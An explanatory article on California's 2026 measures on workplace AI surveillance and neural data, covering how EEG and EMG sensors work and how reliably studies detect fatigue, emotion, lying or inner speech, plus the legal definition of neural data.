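# California's 2026 measures against surveillance with brain and nerve sensors

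## What California lawmakers did in 2026, and what neurotechnology is

On 30 August 2026, a day before its session ended, the California Legislature gave final approval to two bills that affect data from people's brains and nerves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883, which protects workers from certain surveillance tools that use artificial intelligence. He vetoed AB 1542, which would have stopped companies from selling a broad class of personal information, including brain data.

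Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, a Democrat from Inglewood, wrote AB 1883. Its final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data. California law defines neural data as information that comes from measuring activity in the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) or the peripheral nervous system (the nerves in the rest of the body), and that is not inferred from nonneural information. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. The bill sets no starting date, and California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, as the law firm Wiley explains in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). Employers therefore have to comply from 1 January 2027.

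AB 1542, from Assemblymember Christopher Ward, also a Democrat, would have amended the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), the state's main consumer privacy law. The CCPA gives extra protection to a list of "sensitive personal information" that includes neural data. The bill would have barred businesses and their contractors from selling anything on that list to third parties or sharing it with them, with some exceptions, according to CalMatters' *AB 1542* (2026). In the CCPA, "sharing" means only passing data on for advertising based on a person's activity across different services. Newsom vetoed the bill on 27 September. Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* quotes his objection that the "categorical ban" was "a step too far." Under the older rule, which stays in place, consumers have to ask a business to limit its use of their sensitive information.

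### The devices

Neurotechnology is any device that records or alters the activity of the brain or nerves. The California measures deal with devices that record, which differ mainly in how close their sensors are to the nerve cells.

Surgeons place an implant's electrodes in or on the brain, where they can detect the firing of single cells. This gives enough detail to steer a cursor or work out the words a paralyzed person is trying to say. A system that lets the brain communicate with or control an external device is called a brain-computer interface. Khari Johnson's August 2026 LAist article *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* notes that two implant makers, Neuralink and Science Corporation, are based in California.

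Headbands, caps and earbuds can record the brain's electrical activity without surgery, through sensors on the head. This method is called electroencephalography (EEG). The skull and scalp blur the signal, so each sensor picks up the combined activity of a great many cells. Hitachi's SmartCap headband and earbuds from Emotiv, a San Francisco company, both use EEG.

A wristband can detect hand gestures without a sensor near the brain. When a person decides to pinch two fingers together, the command travels down the motor nerves to the forearm muscles, which produce a voltage as they contract. Electromyography (EMG) records that voltage, and software identifies the gesture. Meta's Neural Band, a wristband of this kind, connects to the company's smart glasses. Whether a muscle reading counts as a measurement of the nervous system depends on the legal definition, and the answer matters a good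 deal to any company that sells such a band.

### From a voltage to the word "drowsy"

A sensor's signal goes through several steps before a manager sees a result on a screen, and California's rules apply to different steps. A headband that warns of fatigue is a good example. Manufacturers keep their exact methods private, but textbooks cover the general approach.

Nerve cells pass small currents to one another. When large numbers of them do so in rhythm, the voltage on the skin above them rises and falls by tens of millionths of a volt. Two electrodes in the headband detect the voltage difference between two spots on the head. An amplifier enlarges that difference, and a converter measures it at fixed intervals, say 250 times a second, and stores each measurement as a number. These numbers, in order, are the raw signal.

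A good part of it has nothing to do with the brain. Electrical wiring in the United States hums at 60 cycles per second, sweat makes the voltage drift, and a blink or a clenched jaw can swamp everything else for a moment. A filter deals with the hum and the drift by keeping only the rhythms within a chosen range, for example from 1 to 40 cycles per second. Blinks and jaw movements fall partly inside that range, so the software has to find those stretches and either correct them or throw them out. (Some fatigue systems keep the blinks on purpose, since sleepy people tend to blink more slowly.)

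Next the software cuts the cleaned signal into windows of perhaps four seconds. At 250 measurements a second, each window holds 1,000 numbers, which the software reduces to a few *features*, summary quantities that the designers expect to vary with what they want to measure. In EEG the usual features are the strengths of the signal's rhythms in set bands: theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30). As people grow drowsy, the slower rhythms tend to strengthen relative to the faster ones. A designer might therefore keep a single number *r* for each window, the combined strength of theta and alpha divided by the strength of beta.

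The last step is a trained model. Engineers collect recordings for which they already have an answer, for instance from volunteers who drove a simulator late at night while a computer logged how slowly they reacted. They then adjust the model's internal weights until its output agrees with those answers as often as possible. A very simple model would turn *r* into a probability *p* that the wearer is drowsy:

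*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 2*r*))

With these weights, which are invented for illustration, a wearer whose *r* is 1.5 gets a *p* of 0.12, and a wearer whose *r* is 3.5 gets 0.88. If the maker has set the alarm at 0.8, the second wearer's screen shows "drowsy" and the first wearer's stays blank. Commercial models can have far more weights, and some derive their own features directly from the signal, but their output is still an estimate based on recordings from other people.

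People use "brain data" loosely for three different things. The raw signal is a record of voltage, the features are a summary of that record, and the inference, such as "drowsy", is a claim about a person. The inference can be wrong even when the device has measured the voltage perfectly. If a company keeps the raw signal, it can later run a different model on it, perhaps to look for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, which LAist lists among the conditions that analysts can detect in brain data, but if it keeps only the word "drowsy" and a time of day, it has very little to reanalyze.

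AB 1883 applies at both ends of this chain. It bans collecting neural data, whatever the software concludes from it, and drawing conclusions about emotion from any kind of sensor. Bryan's example of emotion recognition, which CalMatters reproduces from a committee analysis, is software from the company Verint that used no electrodes. It monitored call-center workers for MetLife and Humana to check that they sounded happy and receptive to customers.

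### What the sponsors fear and what the makers promise

In Sacramento, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsor is the outside group that proposes it and campaigns for it. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored AB 1883 together with the Teamsters, a union best known for organizing truck drivers. The coalition argued mainly that AI tools can monitor workers "with zero interruptions", whereas a supervisor watching a camera feed gets tired or looks away. It said these tools can use workers' heart rate, perspiration, facial expressions and eye movements as evidence that they are unproductive. Staff of the State Assembly's privacy committee described the bill's targets as a subset of "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable practices" within the much larger field of workplace monitoring, in which employers can already track even how often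 people go to the bathroom.

Few Californians have ever used a brain sensor. Bryan presents that as a reason to legislate now, telling Johnson, "You'd rather not have horror stories."

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit consumer group that co-sponsored AB 1542, argued for the bill on the grounds that companies routinely sell sensitive information to third parties with no right to it, which can lead to stalking, identity theft and price discrimination. Those risks apply to other sensitive data too, but Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who advises lawmakers on mental privacy, raises a concern specific to brain data. LAist reports that workers at neurotechnology companies have told Farahany their employers are now choosing whether to sell subscriptions, sell expensive devices, or sell cheap devices and make money from customers' brain data. She thinks a ban on sales might settle that choice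 for small companies but would make no difference to a giant such as Meta if it kept the data and used it for its own advertising.

Makers of neurotechnology first cite the people it helps to speak, move or work. Brain sensors and implants already let some users control computers, robots and wheelchairs without using their muscles. Cognixion, a company in Santa Barbara, makes an augmented-reality headset, which contains brain sensors and overlays information on the wearer's view of the room. People with neurological disorders such as ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the body, can use it to message colleagues on Slack or send email through Outlook. Cognixion's founder, Andreas Forsland, compares the technology to automatic doors and curb cuts, which were built for wheelchair users but are now used by everyone.

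The second benefit is safety. Hitachi markets the SmartCap to monitor alertness in trucking and mining, where a driver who nods off can kill people. An electric power company in China has reportedly sent workers home, or taken them off critical posts, after fatigue warnings from sensors in their hats. A device that protects workers can therefore also make them lose a shift.

Emotiv offers a third, more loosely defined benefit, better performance. Its earbuds are supposed to help users notice when they are stressed or tired and respond. The company also says that corporate customers have used its technology: SAP to tailor employee training, Dell to tailor break schedules, and the real estate firm JLL to study whether office layouts affect performance. Kim Old, Emotiv's chief commercial officer, said that these were all experiments and that the company opposes "covert or coercive workplace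 surveillance" with neural data. Bryan's material for the Assembly, however, quoted Emotiv's pitch to employers, in which the company presents understanding a worker's "true mental and cognitive state" as a way to get a better return on investment.

Alexander Kies, who studies neurotechnology and consumers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, told Johnson he expects employers to start by monitoring workers' fatigue and then use the data for management decisions, until it becomes hard to tell whether they collect it for the worker's sake or for control. Nobody has yet seen this happen across an industry. If he is right, lawmakers cannot simply approve the safety devices and forbid the rest, because the same devices may well serve both purposes.

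### How a bill gets to the governor

A bill starts in one house of the legislature, which for both of these bills was the Assembly. It goes first to one or more *policy committees*, which specialize in a subject such as labor or privacy and decide whether the idea is a good one. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to the appropriations committee. That committee puts bills above a set cost on its *suspense file*, a list it works through weeks later in one sitting, without further testimony. Many bills die there, and others come out only after amendment. The full house votes on the bills that get through committee, and the other house then repeats the process.

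Both 2026 bills went onto the suspense file in each house. AB 1883 was amended both times before it came out, while LegiScan's *CA AB1542* (2026) shows that AB 1542 came out unchanged both times.

If the second house changes a bill, the first house must agree to the changes. Both bills won this vote, called *concurrence*, on 30 August. The governor then decides. Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto, and any bill he did not act on would have become law without his signature, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Lawmakers can override a veto with two-thirds of both houses, but this rarely happens, according to LAist. An override takes 54 of the Assembly's 80 members, and AB 1542 won 42 votes when it first passed there in May. The two-year session ended on 30 November 2026, so any new attempt needs a new bill. It would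 also go to a new governor, because Newsom leaves office in January.

### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

The two bills had predecessors. In 2024 lawmakers added neural data to the CCPA's list of sensitive information. A year later Senator Jerry McNerney tried to include it in SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work, because "that's the most personal thing you have, your brain." The references to neural data were removed to seek votes, and Newsom vetoed the remaining bill as too broad. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) recorded the veto in its review of that year's employment laws. McNerney's second attempt, SB 947, became law on the same day as AB 1883 and AB 1331, the latter of which generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports.

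| Date | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2024 | SB 1223 | Newsom signs the bill that makes neural data sensitive personal information under the CCPA |
| October 2025 | SB 7 | Newsom vetoes limits on automated decisions at work |
| 27 September 2026 | AB 1542 | Newsom vetoes the ban on selling or sharing sensitive personal information |
| 30 September 2026 | AB 1883 | Newsom signs the ban on AI surveillance tools that collect neural data or infer emotion at work; in force from 1 January 2027 |
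| 30 September 2026 | SB 947 | Newsom signs the ban on disciplining or dismissing workers solely by automated system; in force from 1 July 2027 |
| 30 September 2026 | AB 1331 | Newsom signs the limits on surveillance in workplace bathrooms |
| Pending in December 2026 | Rules of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) | Businesses that use AI for significant decisions about people, including decisions that draw on brain data, prepare for rules that start in January 2027 |

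## Judging what brain and nerve sensors can reveal about a worker

Software that classifies brain signals produces an answer every time it runs. It will label four seconds of voltage "drowsy" or "alert" even if the recording contains no information about sleepiness. A claim that a headband is "97% accurate" therefore means little unless the reader also knows what the sensor picked up, who wore it, what the researchers counted as a right answer, and whether they tested the model on people whose recordings weren't used to train it.

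A detector that appears to measure brain activity may rely largely on signals from blinks and muscle movements, which reach the same electrodes. This matters a great deal if the device is claimed to read thoughts, but hardly at all if it is only a drowsiness alarm.

Study participants often differ from workers. In *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System*, Fu, So and colleagues (2026) recruited 66 people to test an earpiece. They analyzed stress in 55 of them and mental workload in 44, excluding the others mostly because their signals contained too much interference, such as from movement. Everyone they kept was between 18 and 22, while warehouses employ older people who move all day.

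Engineers label each stretch of recording with the right answer, or *ground truth*. Researchers can't measure drowsiness directly, so they use a stand-in. *Improved drowsiness detection in drivers through optimum pairing of EEG features*, from 2025, lists several from earlier work: how quickly drivers corrected a drifting car, whether they pressed a button to report feeling drowsy, how much of the time their eyes were closed, and how the recording was classed under a standard for scoring sleep. Detectors scored between 81% and 92% against these. But a driver can feel exhausted and still react quickly, so scores against different stand-ins aren't directly comparable.

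The choice of test data can change the result more than anything else. Suppose engineers building a drowsiness detector record ten people for an hour each and cut the recordings into 9,000 four-second windows. If they shuffle the windows and set a tenth aside for testing, nearly every test window has close neighbors in the training set, recorded from the same person a few seconds earlier or later. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) warns that such neighbors share slow drifts in the signal, changes in electrical contact and the brain's general state at that moment. A model can therefore score well by recognizing the stretch of recording, without learning anything about drowsiness. Researchers call this *data leakage*. The usual fix is to train on nine people, test on the tenth, and repeat until each person has been tested once.

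An employer may not need a model that works on strangers, because it can calibrate the headband to each employee. But a fair test would then use data from the same employee on a later day, and testing on shuffled windows doesn't do that either.

### Fatigue and attention

Fatigue is the strongest case for brain sensors at work. It changes the EEG in fairly well-known ways, and several research groups have tested their fatigue detectors on people whose data wasn't used to build them.

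*Simultaneous detection of physical and mental fatigue using limited-channel EEG* (Al Imran, Karmakar and Nasirzadeh, 2026) tested a model that detects fatigue in recordings from the Muse S, a headband sold to consumers. Twelve people wore the headband on three days while they rested, walked or jogged on a treadmill, and then did a mental task that made them switch between letters and numbers. The study classified them as fatigued or not using their own ratings of how tired they felt, with a cutoff based on group averages. On people left out of its training, the model correctly identified 30 of 33 fatigued cases, a *sensitivity* of 91%. It also labeled 33 of the 75 non-fatigued cases as fatigued, so its *specificity*, the share of non-fatigued cases it labeled correctly, was 56%. Fewer than half of its alerts (30 of 63) were right.

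The team accepted that trade on purpose. When it ranked the 15 possible combinations of the headband's four sensors, it gave sensitivity four times the weight of specificity, reasoning that a missed case of fatigue does more harm than a false alarm. That weighting seems sensible for monitoring a crane operator but not for deciding who gets promoted. The team also chose the winning pair of sensors from results on the same 12 people, so the pair might be less accurate on a new group.

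Al Imran and colleagues also reviewed earlier fatigue detectors that used only a few sensors. Two had reported accuracies of 95% and 99%, in tests that can include the same people in both the training and test data.

Zhou, Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *SE-Driven Dynamic Convolution for Adaptive EEG-Based Driver Fatigue Detection*, gave one model both kinds of test. They used two public datasets that other researchers had recorded in driving simulators, with 17-channel and 30-channel laboratory equipment. When the same people were in training and testing, the model scored about 97% on each dataset. On new drivers, it scored 85% on the first dataset, which had 21 people, and 79% on the second, which had 11. It scored only 73% on one driver, many of whose recordings were close to the cutoff between tired and alert and so would be hard for any detector to classify.

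These figures still show that some sign of fatigue carries over from one person to another, but they should be discounted slightly for two reasons. The first set defined fatigue by closed eyelids, and electrodes near the eyes can pick up eye movement, so the model may have been partly tracking the eyes. Dropping the two electrodes closest to the eyes lowered the result on new drivers by only 2.4 points, which suggests that eye movement played a small part. The second set defined fatigue by slow reactions and left out cases that were neither clearly quick nor clearly slow, although a real truck driver spends a lot of time in that middle range.

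The evidence on attention is weaker. In a 2025 paper, *Machine Learning Enabled Reusable Adhesion, Entangled Network-Based Hydrogel*, researchers reported 91% accuracy at classifying attention in 20 people wearing a three-channel headband, but they pooled everyone's data before splitting it into training and test sets.

Beiramvand, Koivula and Lipping (2026), in *Practical flow state detection*, tried to detect *flow*, the state of being fully absorbed in a task. They put consumer headsets, either the Muse-S or Emotiv's Insight, on 45 people who played Tetris at a speed that suited them. Accuracy was 97% when the same people appeared in the training and test data, and 75% on new people. The "relaxed" recordings used for comparison came from one-minute breaks in which the players sat with their eyes closed. Closing the eyes strengthens the alpha rhythm in most people, so a model that only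 told open eyes from closed ones would have appeared to detect flow. The experiment didn't test whether the headsets can distinguish an employee absorbed in a spreadsheet from one just staring at it, which is what a manager would want to know.

The earpiece that Fu and colleagues tested distinguished stress conditions with 77% accuracy across people, but it has a similar problem. The high-stress condition, holding a hand in 5°C water for two minutes, always came last, after a long run of mental tasks, so the model could have been detecting pain or the end of a tiring session. It distinguished two levels of mental workload with 70% to 80% accuracy for arithmetic and finger tapping, but did worse when people had to rotate shapes in their heads, possibly because the brain regions involved are too far from the ear. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence on attention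 and fatigue as more uneven than the evidence on sleep, with many studies using small groups and single tasks.

### Emotion and lying

Much of the apparent success in recognizing emotion from EEG disappears under a stricter test. In *Subject Identity Confounds qEEG Emotion Recognition on DEAP and DREAMER*, Pandilova, Stojmenski and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed two widely used sets of recordings. In DEAP, 32 people watched 40 music videos while wearing a 32-channel EEG. In DREAMER, 23 people watched 18 film clips while wearing an Emotiv EPOC, a low-cost headset. After each video, viewers rated how pleasant their feelings were (*valence*) and how intense (*arousal*).

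The team scored its models by *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "high" example above a randomly chosen "low" one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The DEAP model reached 0.69 for valence and 0.71 for arousal when the team shuffled overlapping windows together. The scores fell to 0.63 and 0.65 when the team kept all the windows from each video together. On new people they were 0.49 and 0.45, no better than guessing.

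The model had mostly learned who was wearing the sensors. The same features identified the person correctly 99.8% of the time in DEAP and 89% in DREAMER. Since some people rate everything higher than others do, knowing who the person is helps predict their ratings. A predictor that ignored the EEG and used only each person's usual ratings accounted for between 42% and 84% of the shuffled models' performance above chance. Each person sat for essentially one session, so part of what identified them may have been how the headset fitted that day. Even so, the result weakens any company's claim that its stored EEG is anonymous.

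Calibration sometimes helps. When Pandilova and colleagues trained a model on a person's own data, the average AUC for valence in DEAP rose from 0.56 to 0.65. They found no reliable gain for arousal, or for either rating with the consumer headset. *EEG-Based Recognition of Self-Imagined Emotions Using Multi-Domain Features and Subject-Specific Calibration*, also from 2026, reports more success. Accuracy fell substantially on new people, then improved steadily as the researchers added data from the person they were testing.

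Other researchers report much better results on people the model wasn't trained on. *Mapping EEG Metrics to Human Affective and Cognitive Models*, a 2025 review, puts accuracy at 70% to 80% for new people, compared with above 90% for known ones. Some of the accuracy on new people may come from the videos they watch. In some datasets, the viewers never report what they feel. The designers decide in advance that a clip is sad and label every recording made during it "sad". A model that can tell which clip is playing can then give the right label without detecting the viewer's emotion, even for a new viewer.

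Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, measured this with three published models and two datasets of that kind, one with 123 people and one with 15. When the test clips were new as well as the people, accuracy dropped by 2 to 44 points, depending on the model and the dataset. They consider this drop a minimum, because an earlier stage of each model had already used data from every clip. An employer who wants to know how a headset will perform in the office would need to test it on new people in new situations, where these models do worst.

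Some employers may care more about honesty than mood. In *Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves*, Nicolescu, Adochiei and colleagues (2026) analyzed recordings from 27 people who wore an Emotiv Insight for two sessions of about 75 seconds, telling the truth in one and lying on instruction in the other. One model correctly classified 99.94% of windows from people whose data was also used in training, a figure the team calls an optimistic upper bound. On new people, a second model classified 66.7% of sessions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and had an AUC of 0.58. *Toward Robust EEG Classification Using Adaptive CNN–Transformer and Inception Architectures*, also from 2026, reports that accuracy on the same recordings was 38 percentage points lower for new people than for people in the training data. Lying on request about a picture is also very different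 from lying to a supervisor about a missing pallet.

Software that infers emotion from faces and voices needs neither electrodes nor a laboratory. Its weak point is how its data is labeled, since developers often label a clip with the emotion an actor was told to portray or the one onlookers think they see. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that adults scowl when angry only about 30% of the time. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating, so software that correctly detects a scowl may still be wrong to infer anger.

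Voice analysis raises a similar problem. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), the California Federation of Labor Unions argued that call-center tools such as Verint's may miss cultural differences in expression and wrongly mark some speech as "aggressive". Emine Akar, a research fellow at the Institute for the Future of Work, warns in HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of 'emotional AI' at work* that such systems may also start "nudging our expressions". Workers could have to sound cheerful for a system even if it cannot detect cheerfulness.

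### Words and hand movements

CalMatters raised the possibility that managers could one day use brain data to gain an advantage in salary negotiations or to stop a union drive. They would need a device that detects words a person thinks but does not say, and so far this has worked only with surgery. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford and other institutions studied four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls movement. When participants imagined speaking sentences, the system decoded them from a vocabulary of 125,000 words with up to 74% accuracy. It also detected some unprompted inner speech, such as numbers when a participant silently counted shapes on a screen. An employer could not ask a cashier to agree to brain surgery and help train the system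 on their own signals, as these participants did.

*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), by Jarod Lévy and colleagues at Meta and partner institutions, tested decoding without surgery on 35 volunteers as they typed sentences from memory. The decoder got 32% of characters wrong on average with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and needs a very large machine in a shielded room. With EEG, it got 67% wrong. The volunteers were moving their fingers, so the study tested the decoding of typing, not of silent thought.

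Attempts to read silent thought from ordinary EEG have had almost no success. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, used three public sets of recordings covering 39 people. They trained a model on each person's recordings and tested it on every other person in the same set, for a total of 482 pairings. After they corrected for the number of tests, no pairing did better than chance.

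Within a single person, the best result was 31% accuracy on five phrases ("hello", "help me", "stop", "thank you" and "yes"), where guessing gets 20%. Even this result failed part of the check for artifacts. Entrants in the competition that supplied the recordings had reported up to 83%. On this evidence, a headband can barely distinguish "yes" from "help me" and cannot show a manager that someone is thinking about a union.

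Sensors can read hand movement more reliably than emotion, because the nerves send the muscles a clear command that a wristband can detect. In *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (2025), Meta's researchers trained EMG models on recordings from thousands of people so that the band would work on new users without calibration. New users made about 0.88 gestures per second and wrote about 21 words per minute by moving their fingers as if holding a pen. Meta sells the band and so has an interest in these results, but the models worked on people whose data wasn't used in training, a test that the emotion studies fail. The band reveals what the hand is doing, which can be sensitive because it includes the text a person writes.

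The table compares the main results. A dash means that the comparison does not apply or that the study gave no comparable figure.

| What the model tried to detect | Equipment | People | Result on known people | Result on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and mental fatigue | Consumer headband | 12 | – | 91% sensitivity, 56% specificity |
| Driver fatigue | Laboratory EEG, driving simulator | 21 and 11 | 97% in both sets | 85% and 79% |
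| Flow, against rest with eyes closed | Consumer headsets | 45 | 97% | 75% |
| Stress from ice water | One-channel earpiece | 55 | – | 77% |
| Pleasant or unpleasant feelings | 32-channel EEG | 32 | AUC 0.69 | AUC 0.49 |
| Lying on instruction | Consumer headset | 27 | 99.9% | 67% |
| Five imagined phrases | Scalp EEG | 15 | 31% (chance 20%) | 21% |
| Imagined sentences | Implant, brain surgery | 4 | Up to 74% | – |
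| Typed characters | Magnetoencephalography, shielded room | 35 | 68% | – |

### How many alerts are right

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose a mine runs 1,000 checks, and in 50 of them the worker really is drowsy. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, a better balance than the consumer headband managed on new people. It catches 45 of the 50 drowsy workers. It also flags 10% of the 950 alert ones, which is 95 people. Of its 140 alerts, 45 are right:

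45 / (45 + 95) = 0.32

So 32% of the alerts are right, and a supervisor who sends home everyone with an alert makes a mistake about two times in three. The reason is that alert workers outnumber drowsy ones by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more alerts than a high success rate among the drowsy. If *b* is the share of checks in which the worker is drowsy (the *base rate*), *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

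share of alerts that are right = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

An accuracy figure does not show any of this. The detector in the example is correct in 900 of 1,000 checks, so its maker can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, but a broken headband that never sounded would be correct in 950.

The same device's alerts are right much more often where drowsiness is common. At the end of a night shift, with 300 drowsy workers in 1,000 checks, it would give 270 true alerts and 70 false ones, so 79% would be right. If it performed as the consumer headband did in the treadmill study, and the number of drowsy workers were the original 50, it would give about 45 true alerts and 418 false ones, so only about one in ten would be right. For nine in ten to be right with 50 drowsy workers, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 5 of the 950 who weren't drowsy, a specificity of about 99.5%.

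More frequent checks produce more false alarms. A headband that checks once a minute makes 600 checks in a ten-hour shift, and at 90% specificity it would give about 60 false alarms for a worker who was wide awake throughout. Makers can reduce false alarms by requiring several positive readings in a row, but this delays the warning.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. If the headband buzzes and the driver stops for coffee, 95 false alarms lead to 95 unneeded breaks, but if each alert goes to a supervisor, 95 people can lose part of a day's pay.

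### Sensors already at work

Outside the laboratory, most of what the public knows about these devices comes from their sellers or from campaigners against them. Wenco, a Hitachi group company that markets the SmartCap headband to mines, advertises "highly accurate measures of alertness and fatigue impairment". Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the claim and concluded that the accuracy of such tools remains an open question. Convincing evidence would come from someone other than the seller, report the share of alerts that were right for drivers outside the training data, and compare accidents among crews with and without the headband.

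The report from the Chinese power company that sent workers home after warnings from their hats shows that an employer will act on such warnings. The account in CalMatters includes no independent check of whether the workers were tired, so it doesn't establish that they were.

The evidence for Emotiv's experiments with SAP, Dell and JLL is what Emotiv told CalMatters. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether Dell's employees did better with breaks timed by brain data than they would have with breaks they chose themselves.

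Emotion software in call centers is further along in daily use. According to the labor federation, the Verint tool at MetLife and Humana monitored employees' tone, made suggestions, and gave supervisors a report on which employees had received the most suggestions. The federation is an advocate that sponsored the bill, and its account includes no measure of how often the suggestions were right. Committee staff also cited a 2019 *New York Times* article on call-center systems that coach workers to sound happier or more empathetic.

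Surveys give a rough idea of how common workplace monitoring is, but they reveal little about brain sensors. Sara Flocks of the labor federation cited two surveys to CalMatters. In the more recent one, 20% of managers used automation for hiring, firing or promotion decisions, and in the other, from 2023, three out of four employers used some form of employee surveillance. The article doesn't describe the samples or the questions, and "some form" could include anything from a headband to software that logs working hours.

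In the Pew Research Center's more specific December 2022 survey of 11,004 US adults, 70% opposed employers' use of face recognition to analyze employees' facial expressions. This is good evidence of what the public dislikes, though the survey covered adults in general and included no question about brain data.

### Brain data against keystrokes and heartbeats

Nita Farahany told CalMatters that neural data does not yet reveal as much about workers as their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate. She is plainly right about keystrokes, because a keystroke log contains an employee's typed messages to colleagues word for word, with no need to infer anything from brain rhythms.

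Employers can learn a good deal from cruder sources. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes documents that Amazon workers filed with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes over union rights. According to the documents, the company uses handheld package scanners to track every minute workers spend off task. Workers can get a written warning for 30 such minutes in a day and be fired for 120. The labor federation also points to Perceptyx, a company that analyzes employee surveys and other information. Perceptyx claimed it could build a "union vulnerability index" of groups likely to organize, which no headband in the studies above comes close to doing.

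*Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*, from 2025, includes an experiment on mental workload in construction, where people worked alongside machines. A model that used EEG was 72% accurate, compared with 60% for pulse and skin sensors. Combining all three raised accuracy to 86%. An employer whose workers already wear wristbands might therefore learn more by adding a headband, a benefit that ranking the sensors against each other tends to obscure.

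Other methods of detecting fatigue are not obviously better than EEG. *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2026) tested an eye-based model on drivers it had not been trained on. Its AUC ranged from 0.54 for one driver, barely above guessing, to 0.78 for another. *Generalizing ECG-based fatigue detection across fatigue-induction paradigms using deep learning*, which uses heart signals, lists the same problems that affect EEG: small samples, inconsistent definitions of fatigue and few independent checks. Farahany's ranking therefore holds for what workers write, do and plan, but brain sensors may already be at least as good as the alternatives at detecting how tired or overloaded workers are.

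Farahany expects the balance to shift as hardware and software improve, but some of the harm she fears does not depend on those improvements. She worries that workers will censor themselves and avoid even thinking about a union in case the device picks it up. Scalp EEG cannot detect such a thought, but an employee who has no way of knowing that has good reason to be careful.

### From fatigue alerts to management

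Alexander Kies predicts that fatigue monitoring will become a management tool, and he expects non-surgical neurotechnology to spread first in the workplace. "We're taking away agency from employees," he told CalMatters. No one has documented an employer disciplining a worker over a brain recording, so the best evidence is how the products work and how employers used earlier ones.

The products would make it easy. Wenco markets the SmartCap as a safety tool that alerts the wearer, but it also tells customers that they own the data, which is stored in the cloud, and can set up their own reports. A mine that bought the headband to prevent crashes could rank its drivers by alertness without buying anything more. Whether AB 1883 would allow a California employer to use the headband at all is a separate question. Emotiv already pitches its tools to employers as a way to improve returns.

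Earlier technology has often followed the pattern Kies predicts. Amazon's scanners track both packages and minutes off task. The call-center software that coached employees also showed supervisors which employees had needed the most coaching. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an investigation in which Oxfam, the anti-poverty organization, noted that employers such as Amazon often present surveillance as a way to keep workers safe. Oxfam found that the scanners' data could lead to automated write-ups of workers who missed production goals.

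Employers also have reasons not to buy the technology. Farahany argues in her book *The Battle for Your Brain* that a loss of trust among employees could wipe out an employer's gains from it. The poor results on attention and emotion may also put off buyers who ask for tests on new people. Fatigue detectors work better, though, and Kies expects employers to buy them first.

If he is right, the errors will go wherever the data goes. The team that tested the consumer headband tuned it to flag too many people, because on a building site a false alarm does less harm than an accident. A manager who opened its log a year later to compare two employees would see the same alerts without that explanation, and the employee with more of them might never have been tired.

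## Defining neural data in law

How much California protects a headband's log of fatigue alerts depends largely on whether the log counts as neural data. The California Legislature's *SB-1223 Consumer privacy* (2024), which amended the CCPA, defines neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" and "not inferred from nonneural information."

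The final text of AB 1883, as reproduced by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy (2026), uses SB 1223's definition but replaces "a consumer's" with "an employee's". Under the CCPA, a consumer is any California resident. An early version of AB 1883 used "a worker's" (Cooley, 2026), and in April 2026 the bill's definition of workers still included independent contractors. The final version protects only employees, which probably excludes genuine contractors.

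The CCPA and AB 1883 differ more in the text around the definition than in the definition itself. The CCPA covers neural data only if it is personal information, which excludes a recording that nobody could reasonably link to a person. AB 1883 has no such condition. The CCPA also defines "infer" as deriving information or conclusions from facts, evidence or other data, while AB 1883 doesn't define it. Each definition applies only within its own statute, so a CalPrivacy rule on what counts as neural data wouldn't automatically bind the Labor Commissioner. A court would still probably read the shared words the same way in both laws.

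### The wording, phrase by phrase

Sensors rarely detect the firing of nerve cells directly. EEG picks up voltage on the scalp, functional MRI tracks blood flow and oxygen in the brain, and PET scans follow radioactive tracers. If "generated by measuring" required direct contact with a firing cell, the definition would cover some implants and little else. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rejected that reading in *SB 1223* (2024), their analysis of the bill for lawmakers before a hearing. They counted a measurement as neural if it shows the effects neurons have on their immediate surroundings.

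California's definition covers only measurements of the nervous system's activity, though scientists often use "neural data" for measurements of its structure as well. A brain scan that shows only the size of a tumor would need protection as health information instead.

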